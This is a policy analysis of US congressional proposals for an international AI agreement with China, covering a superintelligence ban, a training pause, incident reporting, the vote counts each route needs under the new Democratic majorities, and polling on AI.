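The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The United States, under Biden, signed on the first day, as did Britain and the EU. China has not joined. Trump's speech at the UN makes US ratification unlikely while he is President.

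Ratification would do little to limit advanced AI in any case. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by requiring governments to assess the risks of systems they use. It mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, and therefore nearly all training runs, and it does not apply to national defence. Each party must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI, but only uses it considers incompatible with human rights. A government could meet that requirement by concluding that no ban was needed.

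The EU's AI Act has more effect on the leading companies. American and Chinese developers must follow it to sell their models in the EU, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or have a model withdrawn from the market. A developer could still train a dangerous model in Texas or Hangzhou and use it internally without breaking the act. The same gap would remain if every country copied the European rules, unless some also regulated training.

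Britain helped to start the international discussion when it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the summit, the United States, China, the EU and more than 20 other countries recognised that the strongest models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", naming problems of control among the causes. Britain's governing Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies building the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law. Britain joined the American pact on protecting technology in November 2026, so it seems closer to Washington than to the 22 leaders.

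### Where the proposals in Congress have a partner

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have endorsed a permanent ban on superintelligence or a pause in training. The table compares the main requests in Congress with what governments have said or done.

| Request in Congress | Trump administration | China | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI risks | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | 22 leaders want wider cooperation |
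| A channel for emergencies | Agreed, but has not defined an incident | Agreed, but has not defined an incident | 22 leaders want to share incident reports |
| Common tests and audits | Voluntary accord with six companies | Drafting a compulsory standard for agents | Compulsory in part in the EU; 22 leaders want common standards |
| Verification | A Trump adviser says it cannot be done | No offer published | 22 leaders want a UN institution that enables it |
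| Human control of military AI | Understanding reported by Bessent | No written confirmation | Guterres wants to ban autonomous weapons |
| Export controls with allies | Leads them | Opposes them | Nine partners agreed to help protect technology |
| Pause in training | Opposed | None accepted | None proposed |
| Ban on superintelligence | Opposed to global controls | None accepted | None proposed |

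Jacobs and Bera's request is the easiest to satisfy, because the administration and China have already agreed to a dialogue. Liccardo and Kiley's bill could build on that dialogue. If the two governments listed the incidents that each must report, they would make the kind of commitment the bill seeks, and neither would have to slow AI development. Chinese regulators' work on agents gives the experts something to compare. Some US allies are willing to cooperate on the bill's distillation clause, but the developers it targets are in China.

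The Van Hollen letter calls for more than either the US or Chinese government has put in writing. Trump and Xi may already agree on the principle for military AI, so the senators could press them to publish a joint text specifying which weapons it covers. The senators would have to persuade both leaders to accept a mutual pause.

Twenty-two foreign leaders support Ansari, but President Trump does not. VOA reported that by late November she was also calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which the foreign leaders had not requested.

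Sanders and Casar would find allies for the export controls in their international clause, because the administration is already organising those allies. But the allies have agreed only to keep technology away from rivals, not to stop developing it themselves. The 22 leaders' idea of bringing governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold may be the most useful opening for a worldwide ban. Governments would still have to agree on the threshold, and the United States and China would have to attend.

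## Support in Congress and among voters

As of 4 December 2026, neither chamber of Congress appears to have voted on any proposal for an international AI agreement. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the Senate version of the Sanders–Casar bill went to the Commerce Committee. Casar introduced the House version with Ansari on 24 September, and it went to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Neither committee appears to have held a hearing on the bill. Press accounts name no supporters in Congress other than Democrats and Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them.

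Support for the other requests is almost as one-sided. Only Democrats signed the senators' letter to Trump and the House letter of 18 September. Kiley, the main exception, left the Republican Party before he joined Liccardo's bill.

Once the pending bills lapse on 3 January, sponsors can reintroduce the same text immediately, but they have to recruit cosponsors again and the bills start over in committee. By contrast, a treaty that a President sends to the Senate stays with the Foreign Relations Committee from one Congress to the next, so senators who disliked an AI treaty could leave it there for decades without voting it down.

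### The new Democratic majorities

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which used the Associated Press's race calls. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, as CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) reported after the last race. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) put their House total at about 259 of 435, with a recount in Minnesota and runoffs in Louisiana still to come.

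The campaign was mainly about the cost of living and corruption, so the result is weak evidence of what voters want done about AI. Ansari nevertheless wrote on X after the election that the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence.

The incoming leaders have chosen other priorities. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has promised to concentrate on affordability and government accountability, according to NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026). He has worked on AI before, organising a series of private forums for senators in 2023 and publishing a plan with three colleagues in 2024 that asked for much more money for AI research. Neither Schumer nor Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' nominee for speaker, appears to have endorsed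 Ansari's demand.

Van Hollen, who had led the senators' letter asking Trump for a formal agreement with China, challenged Schumer and lost by 38 votes to 12, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. Sanders was among those who said they would vote for Van Hollen. But the contest was about Schumer's leadership rather than AI, and Van Hollen had said that he and Schumer would differ little over the first hundred days.

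Committee chairs will probably matter more than either leader at first, because they decide which bills get a hearing. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and is in line to chair it. If Sanders reintroduces his bill, it will probably go to that committee. Cantwell's own framework calls for audits, tests and a hotline instead of a ban. Warren is in the same position on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls. She signed the letter asking for an agreement with China and cosponsored the bill to restrict chip sales there. Robert Garcia of California expects to chair House Oversight, where the House version of the ban now sits, but he has said he plans to investigate the Trump administration.

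### A ban or testing rules

Democrats broadly agree that Congress should regulate AI but have not agreed on how. The House members who asked Johnson in September to delay the recess conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about the method, CBS News reported. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some members also want companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. AP found no consensus on which proposals would reach a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state laws.

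Sanders, who said in the same week that AI should be a national emergency, wants much more. According to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026), progressives see the superintelligence ban as a top priority for Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress. That makes sense if they expect Trump to block it, since a more sympathetic president could not sign it before January 2029.

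The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill may divide Democrats more than its ban on superintelligence. The Standard reports that companies could not modify covered systems or train them further during the pause, which suggests that updates to existing chatbots would have to stop. The new Democratic senators from Texas, Kansas and Iowa could find the bill hard to defend for that reason.

The narrower rules could still help an international agreement, but a Democrat who votes for audits does not necessarily support a treaty. None of the leading proposals on AP's list requires talks with another country.

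Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March. AP reported that the framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A bill based on it might pass but would contain little that an American negotiator could use in talks about losing control of AI.

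### How many Republican votes each route needs

The table assumes that every member votes, that all 56 senators and 259 representatives on the Democratic side agree, and that the Senate keeps the filibuster.

| What Congress would do | Votes needed | Senate Republicans needed | House Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House resolution stating an opinion | 218 in the House | No Senate vote | 0 |
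| Bill, or approval of an agreement by statute, that Trump signs | 60 in the Senate to end debate, 218 in the House | 4 | 0 |
| The same bill over Trump's veto | 67 in the Senate, 290 in the House | 11 | 31 |
| Article II treaty | 67 in the Senate | 11 | No House vote |

Before the election, Democrats held 47 Senate seats and would have needed 13 Republican votes to end debate and 20 to approve a treaty. The election reduced both numbers by nine.

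A treaty needs fewer votes if opponents are absent, because the Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the senators present. If ten Republicans missed the vote, 60 of the remaining 90 senators would be enough, and Democrats would need only four Republicans. But ending a filibuster takes 60 votes however many senators attend.

Eleven Republicans make up a quarter of the party's new Senate caucus. The last major nuclear treaty with Russia, New START, won 13 Republican votes in December 2010, although a Democratic President had negotiated it. Republicans might find it easier to support an agreement that Trump had negotiated. The Senate can't vote on a treaty that the President has not submitted, so the 11 votes matter only if Trump or a successor wants the agreement.

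Trump would almost certainly veto the Sanders–Casar bill. It would create compulsory licensing before companies release new models, which The Standard reports his Executive Order 14409 rules out. Before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto", though he added that the two sides would probably make deals eventually, NPR reported. On 1 December he named healthcare as a possible subject for a deal, but he has given less encouragement on AI.

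Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Newsweek that coalitions large enough to override Trump are no longer inconceivable, particularly on bills that return power from the President to Congress (Stevenson 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). If he is right, a bill giving Congress a say over chip sales to China has a better chance than a pause.

Four Republican senators is probably too low a target for a bill that Trump might sign. Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution told Newsweek that few senators are near the ideological centre, so a bill that attracts four Republicans may have moved far enough to attract a dozen. A dozen would also be enough for a treaty, but a bill or treaty that attracted that many would be unlikely to include a long pause.

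Congress could also put a small provision into a bill it has to pass. The $100 million that Liccardo and Kiley want for CAISI would fit in one of the 12 annual spending bills, and Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop it. Their instruction to negotiate with China would be harder to attach, since House and Senate rules discourage policy changes in spending bills.

### Republicans who have backed limits on AI

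Several Republicans support restrictions on AI companies, and AP reports that some have joined Democrats in proposals to slow development. Their bills differ widely in what they would do abroad.

| Member | What they have backed | Dealings with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | The 2026 Future of AI Innovation Act; the 2025 amendment that removed the proposal to discourage state AI laws | Standards coalitions with allies, and strict conditions on China |
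| Senator Josh Hawley, Missouri | Compulsory testing before release | A 2025 bill to cut AI ties with China |
| Representative Nathaniel Moran, Texas | The AI Kill Switch Act | None reported |
| Representative Celeste Maloy, Utah | The outline of the SAFE AI Act | None reported |
| Representative Jay Obernolte, California | Audits of the largest developers, with limits on state laws | Standards coalitions, and strict conditions on China |
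| Representative Kevin Kiley, California, formerly a Republican | The Liccardo–Kiley bill | Binding safeguards negotiated with China |

Only Kiley has sponsored a bill that seeks a binding agreement with China. No sitting Republican appears to have done so.

Hawley is the clearest example of why support for safety rules does not imply support for a treaty. His testing bill with Blumenthal is among the strictest domestic proposals. But his Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would prohibit American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones. A joint project to design safety tests, of the kind Liccardo and Kiley want, might violate that law. Hawley could still vote for an agreement with inspections if he thought it would constrain China, but he has shown no sign of asking for one.

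Blackburn's objections to AI companies have little to do with superintelligence. She has worked on children's safety online and on protecting performers from AI copies of their voices, an important issue for Nashville's musicians. She also ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026, a job she could not hold while serving in the Senate.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

Some of these people were on the programme of the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day conference in Washington on 15 September. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, organised it. Common Dreams lists Sanders, Blumenthal and Blackburn among the scheduled speakers, along with Beyer, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, and the economist Daron Acemoğlu were also due to speak. Religious leaders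 took part too.

Sanders and Casar both argued at the event for a deal with China, and Casar admitted he had sometimes held back for fear of sounding alarmist.

The mix of speakers was unusual and probably reflects several different complaints. Unions worry about jobs, churches about human dignity, and Bannon about the power of technology companies. Bannon goes further than most Republicans in Congress. In October 2025 he signed a statement from the same institute calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. None of the Republican senators' bills calls for such a prohibition, and speaking alongside Sanders does not imply support for his treaty.

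The alliance may be more useful for domestic bills. A day later, Beyer led a bipartisan group of House members asking for urgent regulation, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026). Two months after that, he and Maloy published their outline with Jacobs.

### What the polls measure

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", AP reported. The question did not cover remedies. People worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as people worried about extinction, and either group might oppose a treaty.

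Local votes against data centers are weak evidence that voters support limits on what companies may train in them. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers in November, about 33 of which were restrictive and passed. The campaigns were mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

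Poll questions that mention a trade-off better reflect the choice before Congress. Gallup surveyed about 3,100 adults in the spring of 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in technology. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while about one in ten preferred faster development. But most people in the same survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so legislators could cite the survey for or against a pause.

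The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and published it in support of its campaign. The survey found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would lift a ban once scientists had shown that the technology was safe with people who want a ban with no end date. Only the second group wants what Sanders and Casar propose. Few respondents can have had a settled opinion about a technology that does not exist, so the wording of the question probably had a large effect on the result.

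None of these results measures support for a binding agreement with China. A fair question would have to mention what the agreement would require of the United States, for example by asking whether it should stop training larger models if China did the same and each country let the other's inspectors into its data centers. Many people who want slower development might hesitate to accept the inspections.

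Polls about nuclear weapons suggest that public support for an agreement can depend heavily on the details. In the early 1980s, roughly seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, but support dropped sharply when the question added that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up ahead. Opponents of an AI agreement would quickly raise the same two objections.

A group called Irreplaceable has also modelled a new campaign on the freeze movement. AP reported that the group began spending at least $1 million this week to demand a halt to all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks Republican resistance will collapse quickly once it starts to weaken. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", though both are advocates and have reason to sound hopeful.

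The original nuclear freeze movement had wide public support but did not achieve a freeze. In November 1982, eight of the nine states that voted on a freeze approved it, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The Senate set aside a similar measure that October. Reagan opposed the freeze throughout, although some historians think the pressure made him more eager to negotiate the missile treaty he signed in 1987. In January, House Democrats could pass a resolution calling for an AI pause without any Republican votes, even if 41 of their own members voted against it, but Trump would be free to ignore it.
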